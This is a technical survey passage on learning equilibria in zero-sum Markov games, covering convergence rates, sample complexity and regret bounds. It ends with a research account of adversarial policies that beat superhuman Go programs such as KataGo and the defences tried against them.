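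Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, removed the batches. Their algorithm doesn't even require the information that there is an opponent. The learner keeps a table of values q for its own actions in each state and chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(q(a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how much it explores. When it updates an entry, it divides the step size by the probability of the action, so that the values of rarely chosen actions keep up with the others. It also keeps a separate estimate of each state's value, which changes more slowly. In their example, the step sizes on the c-th visit to a state are 1/c^0.9 for the table and 1/c for the state's value, so the table's step size is twice as large after a thousand visits and four times as large after a million.

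If the temperature falls to zero slowly enough, the value estimates converge to the true values of the game. Weighted averages of the strategies also converge, but the theorem gives no rate, and Cai and colleagues point out that the strategies themselves may still cycle. If the temperature stays above zero, the estimates end up within a fixed distance of the true values. In a test game with five states, three actions and γ = 0.6, where values can range from −2.5 to 2.5, the bound on this distance is just under 0.007.

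Cai and colleagues were the first to prove a last-iterate rate for fully uncoupled learners who update after every move. They used entropy regularization that fades over time. Earlier methods of this kind included the entropy bonus in the value estimates, so each player had to tell the other how random its strategy was. Cai and colleagues removed the need for this communication by using the bonus in the strategy updates but not in the values. After t moves, the duality gap is at most proportional to t^(−1/(9+ν)), where ν can be any positive number. A smaller ν gives a faster rate but a much larger constant, because the bound contains L^(2+1/ν), where L is the longest expected time to travel between two states. At ν = 0.1, this factor is L^12.

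### Zhang's algorithm

In 2026 Zhang improved this rate to t^(−1/4) with Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD). "TD" stands for temporal difference, the gap between the current estimate of a state's value and a new estimate made after seeing one reward and one next state. The design starts from the earlier bound, which shows that the duality gap of the whole game is small if the players nearly solve each one-step matrix game and the Shapley operator would barely change the values. ARTD has to reduce both errors at once, although progress on one disturbs the other.

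In Cai and colleagues' method, a single set of value estimates does two jobs. It averages out the noise in the observations, which should happen quickly, and it defines the matrix games, which should change slowly. ARTD gives each job its own numbers. The list w holds the values that define the matrix games, and the list z is a faster running average of what the learner observes. With rewards multiplied by 1 − γ, as in the earlier bound, all values lie between 0 and 1. Both lists start at 1/2. Learning then proceeds as follows:

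1. In state s, the player draws an action from its strategy there, and sees its payoff and the next state s′. It recovers the first player's reward r and computes the target Y = (1 − γ)·r + γ·w(s′).
2. It updates its strategy in s. Leaving regularization aside, the chosen action becomes more likely if Y was better for the player than w(s), and less likely if it was worse. A log barrier of strength τ and a minimum probability for every action keep the strategy from becoming too one-sided.
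3. It updates the running average, z(s) ← (1 − κ)·z(s) + κ·Y.
4. Once every state has come up at least once since the last revision, the player revises w and τ. Each w(s) moves towards z(s) by β times the difference between them, but the difference counts for at most τ. Then τ falls by a small fraction.

The cap in the last step keeps the matrix games from changing faster than the players can adapt, and it also guarantees progress. When an estimate is far from the value the Shapley operator would assign, it moves by βτ toward that value. The value may also move, but by at most γβτ, because the operator is a contraction. Each such revision therefore shrinks the gap by at least (1 − γ)βτ.

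How fast τ falls depends on the largest difference between z and w anywhere in the game. If this difference is no more than τ, then τ falls at full speed, and if it is ten times τ, then τ falls a tenth as fast. This prevents the regularization from disappearing while the players are still learning the wrong matrix games.

The rate follows from the step sizes. Once τ is small, β is proportional to τ⁴, and each revision reduces τ by a fraction proportional to β. Reaching a given τ therefore takes a number of revisions proportional to 1/τ⁴. Since the duality gap is proportional to τ, the number of moves needed grows as accuracy^−4.

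Zhang compares this with earlier last-iterate guarantees, including a 2024 guarantee by Zaiwei Chen and colleagues for learners who move towards best responses. The last column of the table omits constants and logarithms.

| Method | Strategies that the guarantee covers | Bound on the duality gap after t moves | Moves for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | those at the end of a run of fixed length | t^(−1/8) | 100 million |
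| Zaiwei Chen and colleagues | those at the end of a run, on average over runs | t^(−1/8) | 100 million |
| Cai and colleagues | those in use at every move | t^(−1/(9+ν)) | just over 1 billion |
| Zhang (ARTD) | those in use at every move | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 |

The constants are large, so nobody should expect to solve a real game in 10,000 moves. In the simplified form of Zhang's bound, the number of moves also contains the factor (A + B)⁴·(L + 1)/(1 − γ)⁹, where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players. With two actions each and γ = 0.75, this factor is 67 million times L + 1. The bound describes the worst case, and the comparison between the methods is more informative than the totals.

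The exponent cannot be improved much, because Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that uncoupled learners with bandit feedback cannot in general converge faster than t^(−1/4) in the last iterate, even in matrix games, which are Markov games with one state. Faster rates are possible if the players see each other's actions, and coordinated learners who may output an average need far fewer samples.

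ARTD also requires both players to start from the same estimates and know how many actions the other has. Each can work out r from its own payoff, so they then compute identical lists w and z throughout without exchanging messages. Sayin and colleagues' learners need neither condition, but their guarantee is weaker.

### The assumption that every state stays reachable

Wei and colleagues, Cai and colleagues and Zhang all assume that the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some finite number L, whatever fixed strategies the two players follow. Without such an assumption, a game might enter a state it can never leave, and the players could not improve their strategies in the other states.

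This condition is very restrictive. Littman's grid soccer violates it because the position never changes if both players always stand still. The runner's game violates it because the game ends. In most board games, a player can avoid a position forever by never making the moves that lead to it. The condition mainly suits games in which chance keeps moving the state around regardless of what the players do.

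A game can be altered to satisfy this condition. If every move of grid soccer had a 1% chance of sending the game to a random one of its 760 states, L would be at most 76,000 under any strategies. This would contribute a factor of about 17 to Zhang's bound on the duality gap and about 4 × 10¹⁴ to Cai and colleagues' bound with ν = 1. But the altered game may have a different equilibrium from the original.

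Sayin and colleagues need a much weaker condition when the temperature stays above zero. They require only that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, since learners who keep exploring will eventually take it. Grid soccer meets this condition. If the temperature falls to zero, their proof needs a condition closer to the strict one.

Cai and colleagues also have a result, which they call path convergence, that makes no assumption about reachability. At each state that comes up during play, they measure how far the players' strategies are from equilibrium in the one-step matrix game, taking the true values of later states as given. Averaged over time, this distance shrinks as t^(−1/10), so both players are close to equilibrium on all but a vanishing share of moves. The result does not cover states that rarely or never come up, so the strategies can still be weak against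 opponents who steer the game there.

### Learners who never stop exploring

The learners studied by Zhang and by Cai and colleagues reduce their regularization towards zero. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) instead studied learners that explore at a constant rate in zero-sum games without states. As in Sayin and colleagues' method, each learner chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is its estimate of the action's payoff and T is its exploration rate. When T is close to 0, the learner almost always picks the action with the highest Q, and when T is very large, it picks almost uniformly.

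If every learner's T is positive, play converges to a single point from any start in which all actions have some probability. This point is the quantal response equilibrium, where each player's probabilities satisfy

p(a) = exp(r(a)/T) / Σ exp(r(a′)/T), summing over all of the player's actions a′

and r(a) is what action a earns against the others' strategies at that same point. Better actions are more likely, but no action has probability zero.

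The proof tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current strategies are from that point. Its rate of change has one part from the payoffs and one from exploration. The payoff parts cancel because one player's gains are the other's losses. The exploration part is always negative and proportional to T, so the divergence shrinks exponentially. At T = 0 the exploration part is zero and the divergence no longer shrinks. In the paper's matching-pennies experiment, the learners then circled the equilibrium.

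In the same experiment, exploration shifts play away from the Nash equilibrium. The game is a version of matching pennies in which the first player receives 2 if both play heads or both play tails, −2 for heads against tails, and 0 for tails against heads. The second player's payoffs are the first player's multiplied by −2. At the Nash equilibrium, the first player plays heads with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Solving the formula above with T = 1 for both players gives heads probabilities of 0.32 and 0.54, and T = 0.1 gives 0.33 and 0.65. A best response to the second player's strategy earns the first player 0.92 at T = 1 and 0.69 at T = 0.1, compared with a game value of 0.67. Constant exploration therefore makes play stable but somewhat exploitable, and lowering it gradually brings the players to the Nash equilibrium.

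The theorem describes learning in continuous time with exact average payoffs, so it leaves out the noise of bandit feedback and the changing states of a Markov game.

### More than two players, and payoffs that do not cancel

Leonardos and colleagues proved their result for networks of any size. Each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, and everyone's payoffs, suitably weighted, add up to zero. With more than two players, such games can have many Nash equilibria with different payoffs. In one experiment, seven players in a row each tried to match the next player's choice and differ from the previous player's. Without exploration, the players in even positions settled on a different mixture in each of 100 runs. When only the first three players explored, the outcomes for the fourth and sixth still varied between runs. When all seven explored, every run ended at the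 same point.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) extended last-iterate convergence to networks with changing states. The players combine optimistic steps with entropy regularization, and the number of rounds they need grows only slightly faster than 1/error. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes about ten times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many moves for ARTD. But Ma's players need much more information. They know all the rewards and transition probabilities, and they reveal their full strategies to one another after every round. The game must also have a fixed length, and only players who are linked to everyone else may influence the next state.

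The fixed length matters because Park and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in networked games that go on indefinitely with discounting, finding an approximate equilibrium whose strategies depend only on the state is PPAD-hard in general. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game with general payoffs, and nobody knows an efficient method for its hardest problems. With three or more players, zero-sum payoffs are therefore not enough to make an equilibrium easy to find.

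If payoffs need not cancel at all, the intractability mentioned earlier extends to approximate equilibria, and learners may never reach an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no deterministic adjustment rule of a broad class leads to Nash equilibrium in every game if each player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Mazumdar and colleagues that independent gradient learners can fail to converge in a standard class of control problems with several players, even when they start close to an equilibrium. Research on general payoffs therefore often aims for correlated equilibrium, a weaker goal in which the players may follow a shared random signal. Ma reports fast methods for computing such an equilibrium when the game is known.

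In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, a learner might aim to do as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight against any opponent, including one whose strategy keeps changing. Wei and colleagues note that this is computationally hard, so their guarantee against other opponents covers only those with a fixed strategy.

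## How many samples it takes to learn an equilibrium

Convergence proofs often assume that the learner keeps visiting every state. In practice, it has to find the states it knows little about, even if the opponent steers play away from them, and visit each one many times because outcomes there are partly random.

A method's sample complexity also depends on how the learner gets its data. A learner with a simulator, which theorists call a generative model, can pick any state and pair of actions and sample the next state, so it never has to work out how to reach a state. An online learner plays the game from the start and sees only the states that come up. An offline learner has only a fixed record of past games.

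Most results in this section concern games of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the total is at most H. There are S states, one player has A actions and the other has B, and the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. The accuracy ε is the most that either player could gain by switching to a best response. The formulas omit constant and logarithmic factors.

### Estimating the game and then solving it

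With a simulator, the simplest approach is the plug-in method:

1. For every combination of state, action pair and step, query the simulator N times.
2. Estimate each transition probability by how often that next state came up.
3. Solve the estimated game by backward induction, as if it were the real one.

Chen and colleagues show that, for any ε up to √H, N samples of each combination of state, step and the two players' actions are enough to learn an ε-approximate equilibrium, with N proportional to H³/ε². There are S·H·A·B such combinations, so the total number of samples is proportional to S·H⁴·A·B/ε².

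The ε² appears because the error in an average of N random observations shrinks as 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The H³ comes from adding up errors over the H steps. Each step contributes an error of about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value. The variances σ² add up to at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most H², so the H values of σ add up to at most H√H. Bounding each σ separately by H would give a looser total of H². The total error is therefore about H^1.5/√N, and setting this equal to ε gives N = H³/ε².

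If a game has 1,000 states, 10 steps and 50 actions for each player, and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total reward), the method needs 1,000 samples for each of 25 million combinations of state, step and action pair, or 25 billion in all. Most of these samples go to action pairs that good players would rarely or never choose.

### From a product to a sum

A player only needs to know how well each of its own actions does against the opponent's current strategy, not the result of every pair of actions. No-regret learning makes use of this. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned against the same opponent moves by always playing the best single action in hindsight. A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero, whatever the opponent does.

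Suppose two such learners play a matrix game, the first earns u per round on average, and their average regrets are δ₁ and δ₂. Then every row earns at most u + δ₁ against the second player's average strategy, and the first player's average strategy earns at least u − δ₂ against every column. The duality gap of the two average strategies is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂. The amount of data each player needs to reduce its regret depends on its own number of actions, not the opponent's.

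Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, extended this to Markov games with a method called Q-FTRL. The last four letters stand for "follow the regularized leader", a no-regret rule that favours the actions with the best estimated results so far but keeps some randomness. Q-FTRL starts at the last step of the game and works back. At each step it runs a number of rounds proportional to H³/ε², and a round goes as follows:

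1. In every state, and for each of the first player's actions, the method draws an opposing action from the second player's current strategy and queries the simulator for that pair. It then does the same with the roles reversed, so each state takes A + B queries.
2. Each player updates its estimate of what each of its own actions is worth.
3. Each player updates its strategy with the no-regret rule.

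After the last round, the method averages the strategies to get the strategy for that step, then moves to the step before. The sampling is adaptive because the queries follow the players' current strategies, so few go to actions the opponent has already learned to avoid. A bonus makes the value estimates optimistic, so each is likely to be at least what the player could earn with a best response. Basing the bonus on the estimated variance keeps the power of H in the sample count down to four.

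The total number of samples is proportional to S·H⁴·(A + B)/ε². When each player has 50 actions, the factor from the number of actions falls from 2,500 to 100, and the earlier example takes 1 billion samples instead of 25 billion. The reduction is small in games with few actions, such as grid soccer, where each player has five actions and the factor falls only from 25 to 10.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of S·H⁴·max(A, B)/ε² samples. This is plausible because in some games only one player's actions matter, and that player faces an ordinary one-agent problem. Since A + B is at most twice max(A, B), Q-FTRL is optimal for two players up to constants and logarithms. The plug-in method's sample count exceeds the bound by a factor of min(A, B), which is 50 in the example.

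### Exploring by playing

Online learners have to reach a state before they can learn about it. In self-play, one program runs both sides and can make them cooperate on exploration. Yu Bai and Chi Jin gave one of the first guarantees for self-play in 2020. Their method keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each state's value. The first player uses the upper estimate and the second uses the lower one, so a state where the estimates are far apart looks good to both players, and play tends to go there.

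Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) review how these rates improved in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*. Bai and Jin's method needed S²AB/ε² episodes, ignoring factors of H, where an episode is one complete play of the game. Later in 2020, Bai and colleagues reduced this to SAB/ε² with a form of Q-learning, and then to S(A + B)/ε² with V-learning.

V-learning stores one value for each state and step, with no entries for the opponent's actions. Every value starts at the highest possible total reward. When a state comes up, the player draws an action from its strategy there and sees the reward and the next state. It then moves the stored value towards the sum of the reward, the next state's stored value and a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate. A no-regret rule updates the strategy in that state. The player never needs to see the opponent's action. The guarantee applies to strategies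 built from the whole training run and doesn't imply last-iterate convergence.

V-learning's sample bound grows with A + B instead of A·B, but it has a higher power of H. Li and colleagues give the bound as H⁵·S·(A + B)/ε² episodes, compared with H³·S·A·B/ε² for a 2021 method by Qinghua Liu and colleagues that estimates the whole game. With 50 actions each, V-learning has the lower bound only if the game is shorter than five steps. For ten steps its bound is four times as high, although it still uses much less memory. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes V-learning as optimal in S, A and B but not in H. Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the best possible dependence on H in online play was still unknown. It might be H³, as with one agent, or an opponent might make it worse.

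### Learning from records of past games

Freihaut and colleagues' three-state game showed that a learner with only records of equilibrium play cannot always recover an equilibrium. Their 2025 results also show how much data is enough when the records do cover the game, which depends mainly on a coefficient called C_max. Suppose one player keeps to the recorded equilibrium strategy while the other plays a best response to some strategy, not necessarily the equilibrium one. C_max is the largest factor by which such a pairing could visit a state more often than the records do.

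If one in 1,000 recorded plays of the three-state game enters the matching game, C_max is 1,000, because an opponent could enter it every time. The proof uses two versions of the matching game whose values differ by ε. Telling them apart takes about 1/ε² visits to the matching game, so it takes about C_max/ε² recorded plays, which is 100,000 for ε = 0.1. If no recorded play enters the matching game, C_max is infinite, and the learner's expected duality gap is at least (H − 1)/60 for some games, however many records it has.

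Behaviour cloning, which copies how often the recorded players chose each action in each state, is enough to learn an equilibrium when C_max is finite. A sample of H⁴·S·max(A, B)·C_max²/ε² records is known to be enough. This bound depends on ε in the same way as the lower bound, but it grows with the square of C_max, so in the example it is at least 1,000 times the lower bound.

The requirement on the records disappears if the learner can ask an expert what it would do in any state. For each state and step, Freihaut and colleagues' MAIL-WARM method fixes one player at the expert's strategy and trains the other with a single-agent method, rewarding it only for being in that state at that step. The resulting strategies reach the parts of the game that equilibrium play avoids. The learner then plays them, asks the expert about the states it visits and copies the answers. The number of questions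 grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁸ for the best earlier method. At ε = 0.1, these factors are 100 and 100 million. The bound also contains S³, where S is the number of states, and this term is a billion for a game with 1,000 states.

### Sampling a game from a posterior

Posterior sampling explores through random guesses about the game, whereas optimistic methods explore by overestimating what they have not seen. In *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each player starts with a prior distribution over possible games and updates it by Bayes' rule after every episode. At the start of an episode, the player draws one game from its current distribution, solves it, and plays that game's equilibrium strategy until the episode ends. Parts of the game with little data vary a lot between draws, so some draws make them look promising and the player goes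 there. As data accumulates, the draws come to resemble the real game.

Yueh and colleagues measure regret against the value of the game. With rewards between −1 and 1, expected regret after K episodes is at most 37·H·S·√(A·B·H·K·log(S·A·B·H·K)). The bound holds whatever method the opponent uses, provided the player sees the opponent's actions. It depends on the product A·B, and the constant makes it loose.

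Experiments tested posterior sampling on a 3 × 3 grid game with 81 states and four actions per player, in which one player tries to get away from the other for ten steps. A player can fall short of the game's value by at most 10 per episode, so the bound on average regret is uninformative until it drops below 10, which takes about 50 billion episodes. In the experiments, regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes, so the method did far better in practice than its guarantee. Regret was highest against an opponent who knew the game and played its equilibrium strategy. It was lowest against one using fictitious play, which best-responds to the opponent's past behaviour in an estimated game. When both players used posterior sampling, regret stayed near zero, but that is weak evidence of equilibrium, since two equally poor players could produce the same result.

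### Opponents outside self-play

An agent that faces someone else's program controls only its own side. Ideally, it would exploit a weak opponent to earn more than the game's value. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of an opponent who plays K games of rock-paper-scissors, choosing rock in the first half and paper in the second. The equilibrium strategy would win as often as it loses on average, while playing paper throughout would win K/2 games and tie the rest.

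In a matrix game like this one, a no-regret learner does nearly as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Tian and colleagues proved that this is not possible in general in Markov games when the opponent's actions are hidden. Their game works like a combination lock, with H steps and two states at each step. One state means the learner is still on the winning path, and the other means it has left. In every episode, the opponent decides at random which state is which. The learner picks one of two actions at each step, and only the reward at the end depends on whether it stayed on the path.

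In a game of H steps, one fixed rule, given by a code of H binary digits, wins every time. But the opponent keeps relabelling the states, so the learner cannot tell whether its last action was right and has to guess the whole code at once. There are 2^H codes, and regret over K episodes is at least proportional to the smaller of √(2^H·K) and K. In a game of 40 steps, the learner needs on the order of a trillion episodes before its average regret can start to fall.

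Learning remains hard even when the learner sees the opponent's actions. Liu, Wang and Jin studied an opponent with a single fixed strategy that can depend on everything that has happened in the episode. In their game, the opponent alone chooses the next state at every second step. It can therefore imitate an environment with a hidden state, and learning to act in such environments can take exponentially many episodes. If the opponent reveals its full strategy after each episode, the learner can keep its regret over K episodes to about √K, measured against the best fixed strategy that uses only the current state and step. The computation is still hard, even when the learner knows the game and the opponent picks from a small known list of strategies.

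This is why most guarantees against arbitrary opponents only compare the learner with the value of the game. Tian and colleagues adapted V-learning to this setting and proved that its regret over K episodes grows no faster than K^(2/3) against any opponent, regardless of how many actions the opponent has. The bound on average regret therefore falls as K^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many episodes.

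Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, propose a benchmark between these two, the value of a restricted game in which the opponent may play, in each state, only the strategies it played there. Against a fixed opponent, this is what a best response earns. Their version of V-learning restarts the learner in each state from time to time, and an outer procedure adjusts how often based on signs that the opponent has changed. If the opponent switches strategies L times, regret is at most about √(L·K), so the learner does well against opponents who rarely change. The worst-case rate is still K^(2/3).

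V-learning has trouble with late changes in the opponent's play because its estimates lag behind. Suppose a state comes up in each of a million episodes, and the opponent causes no loss in the first 990,000 and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. At the end, the average loss over all visits is only 0.01. The learner's estimates during those last 10,000 episodes add up to about 50, while its actual losses add up to 10,000. Giving more weight to recent episodes shortens the lag but makes the estimates noisier.

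In November 2026, the same group avoided this problem. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves a worst-case regret bound of H^1.5·S·√(A·K) against the restricted-game benchmark. The method keeps a large collection of tables, each a complete guess at the value of every state, and gives each table a weight and its own strategies. After an episode, it reduces the weight of tables whose predictions at successive steps don't fit what happened. The collection can contain up to (H·K + 1)^S tables, which is about 10^80 for 20 states, 10 steps and 1,000 episodes. The result shows that the learner has enough information to learn at this rate, but no practical algorithm does so yet.

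The proofs guarantee that an agent outside self-play earns close to the game's value, and more if the opponent is steady. They also take the opponent's past strategies as given, although an opponent who reacts to the agent would have played differently against a different strategy. *Policy regret* compares the agent's earnings with what a fixed strategy would have earned, taking the opponent's reactions to that strategy into account. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that keeping policy regret low is statistically hard in general. If the opponent's reactions are predictable enough, policy regret can be held to about √T after T episodes, but some steps of the methods that achieve this require too much computation to be practical.

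## Go: superhuman programs that still lose to a trained opponent

The sample bounds in the previous section grow with the number of states, and Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so a program cannot learn the game one state at a time. Instead, the strongest programs use a neural network that estimates the value of a new position from its resemblance to positions it trained on. These programs play far better than any professional, but they can lose almost every game to an opponent that amateurs beat.

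Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 board. A player removes an opposing group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White receives a few points for moving second, plus a half point that rules out draws. A "superko" rule forbids recreating an earlier position, so no game lasts forever.

In Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, so an optimal strategy can be deterministic, and backward induction would solve the game if the board were small enough. One colour can force a win, though nobody knows which. A perfect player would always win with that colour, and would win with the other whenever the opponent made a losing mistake. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players swap colours after each game, the value of the game is 0, so no opponent can do better than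 break even against a perfect player.

### Learning from search and self-play

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from only the rules and won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

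The network in these programs has two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates who will win from the current position. Before every move the program runs a tree search, and after the game it learns from what the searches found:

1. From the current position, the search follows the move with the highest score, does the same from the resulting position, and continues until it reaches a position it has not examined before.
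2. The network evaluates the new position, and the search adds this estimate to the running average of every move on the path. One such pass is a "visit".
3. After a set number of visits, the program plays a move, favouring those with the most visits.
4. When the game ends, training moves the policy output towards the shares of visits and the value output towards the actual result.

The score of move a in position s is

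Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average estimate for the move so far, P is the probability from the policy output, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search to moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, but later positions give the player a 40% chance of winning after A and 60% after B. With c = 1, about 34 of the first 100 visits in a search go to A and 66 to B. After 1,600 visits, only about 155 have gone to A. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards B, so the next search starts from better proposals.

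In a turn-based game, the Shapley operator just takes the value of the best move for the player whose turn it is. AlphaZero's tree search does roughly this, several moves deep, for the current position. Unlike the operator, which updates every state on each pass, AlphaZero trains its network only on positions from its own games.

KataGo, an open-source program published by David Wu in 2019, trains in the same way but much more efficiently. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) because it was the strongest publicly available program. An early version, trained for the equivalent of 513 days on one V100, a data-centre processor, beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The version they attacked had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days.

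### Training an opponent to make a program fail

The idea for the attack came from a 2019 study of simulated physical contests. Adam Gleave and colleagues took humanoid agents trained by self-play, froze their strategies, and trained a new opponent against each one. The new opponents won without learning to do the task well. For example, a blocker might fall to the ground in front of a runner, who would then stumble. Gleave and colleagues called such an opponent an "adversarial policy". The frozen agents played worse than humans would, so more skilled agents might not have had this weakness. Wang and colleagues tested this possibility on KataGo.

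Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training it could also query KataGo's network on any position, although it could not read the network's internal weights. KataGo's strategy stayed fixed. The training resembled AlphaZero's, with four changes:

- The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- Its tree search used KataGo's policy output to predict KataGo's replies.
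- Its network started from random values, which encouraged it to look for weaknesses instead of copying good play.
- It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo without search, then stronger versions, then versions with more and more search.

Training the first adversary took 20 V100 days, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting how games end. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer Go rules that KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones can cancel a player's claim to a large area. Human players would normally agree that such stones were lost. KataGo passed before removing them, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

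Repeating the attack against the corrected program produced a second adversary with a different method. It leads KataGo into building a large group of stones that closes on itself in a ring, then captures the whole group. KataGo's network underestimates the danger to such a group. It typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to recover.

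This adversary took 2,223 V100 days to train, about 14% of KataGo's training total. The table shows its results against the original program, without the rule on passing. The adversary used at most 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

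Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. More search helps KataGo, but does not make it safe from the adversary. The last two rows rest on 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help it, which suggests that its advantage does not come from reading further ahead.

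Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the adversary's method by studying its games. Playing without computer help on a public server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a head start with which a professional would beat almost any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. The adversary won less often against programs it had not trained on: 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are still high for an opponent that amateurs can beat.

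### Playing strength and exploitability

The Elo system, widely used in games such as chess and Go, rates players by their results against one another. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo. But KataGo is far above every professional, and professionals are far above the amateurs who beat the adversary. These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single list of ratings can be consistent with all of them.

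Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real-world games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases. The attack on KataGo is a counterexample at a level of play above the best humans.

Exploitability, unlike a rating, measures how far a player's average result against its worst-case opponent falls below the value of the game. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an adversary that wins 97.3% of its games and loses the rest averages 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 per game. The value of the game is 0 if the players take each colour equally often, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. At ten million visits, the lower bound is 0.44.

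Grid soccer showed the same split on a small scale, but KataGo is a stronger example because its rating is so high. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues independently found a similar result with a proprietary copy of AlphaZero. Their trained opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version with only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary for another 1,155 V100 days against the new versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured a ring, in a slightly different way. Each gain in the win rate took more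 computing than the last, so much more of KataGo's defensive training might make an attack require too much computing to be practical.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the limits of this kind of repair. They studied later versions of KataGo, for which the share of special starting positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent, and built two defences of their own.

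The first defence was an arms race in nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it reliably beat the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The second defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and won two of three games against professionals.

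| Defence | Result against earlier attacks | New attack and its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Special starting positions in KataGo's training | The original adversary stopped winning | Ring attack: 56% at 65,536 visits. "Gift" attack: 91% at 512 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries | Last adversary in the series: 42% at 65,536 visits. Newly trained adversary: 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
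| Vision transformer | The original adversary won 2.5% at 512 visits | Retrained adversary: 78% at 65,536 visits |

The attacks usually took much less computing than the programs they beat. The new adversary in the second row used under 5% as much as its target, and the last adversary in the series used 26%. But the 4% in the same row is a real gain for the defence, because the new adversary's success didn't carry over quickly to higher search settings, as the original adversary's had.

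The gift attack is the only entry in the table that does not involve a ring. The adversary sets up a situation in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then take one back. The superko rule forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo's network receives information about which moves are illegal as an input, and the sacrifice would have gained nothing even without the rule.

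Ring attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the small group of stones inside it, but human players can treat them as one problem because these differences don't make defence harder for them. The networks learned to handle each version and then failed on the next. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a program. In their arms race, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

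Methods that find weaknesses with less computation would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches directly for game situations that an agent handles badly, without training an opponent or requiring knowledge of the agent's design. These situations could serve as training positions, although a situation matters less if no opponent can bring it about.

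### Why self-play leaves these gaps

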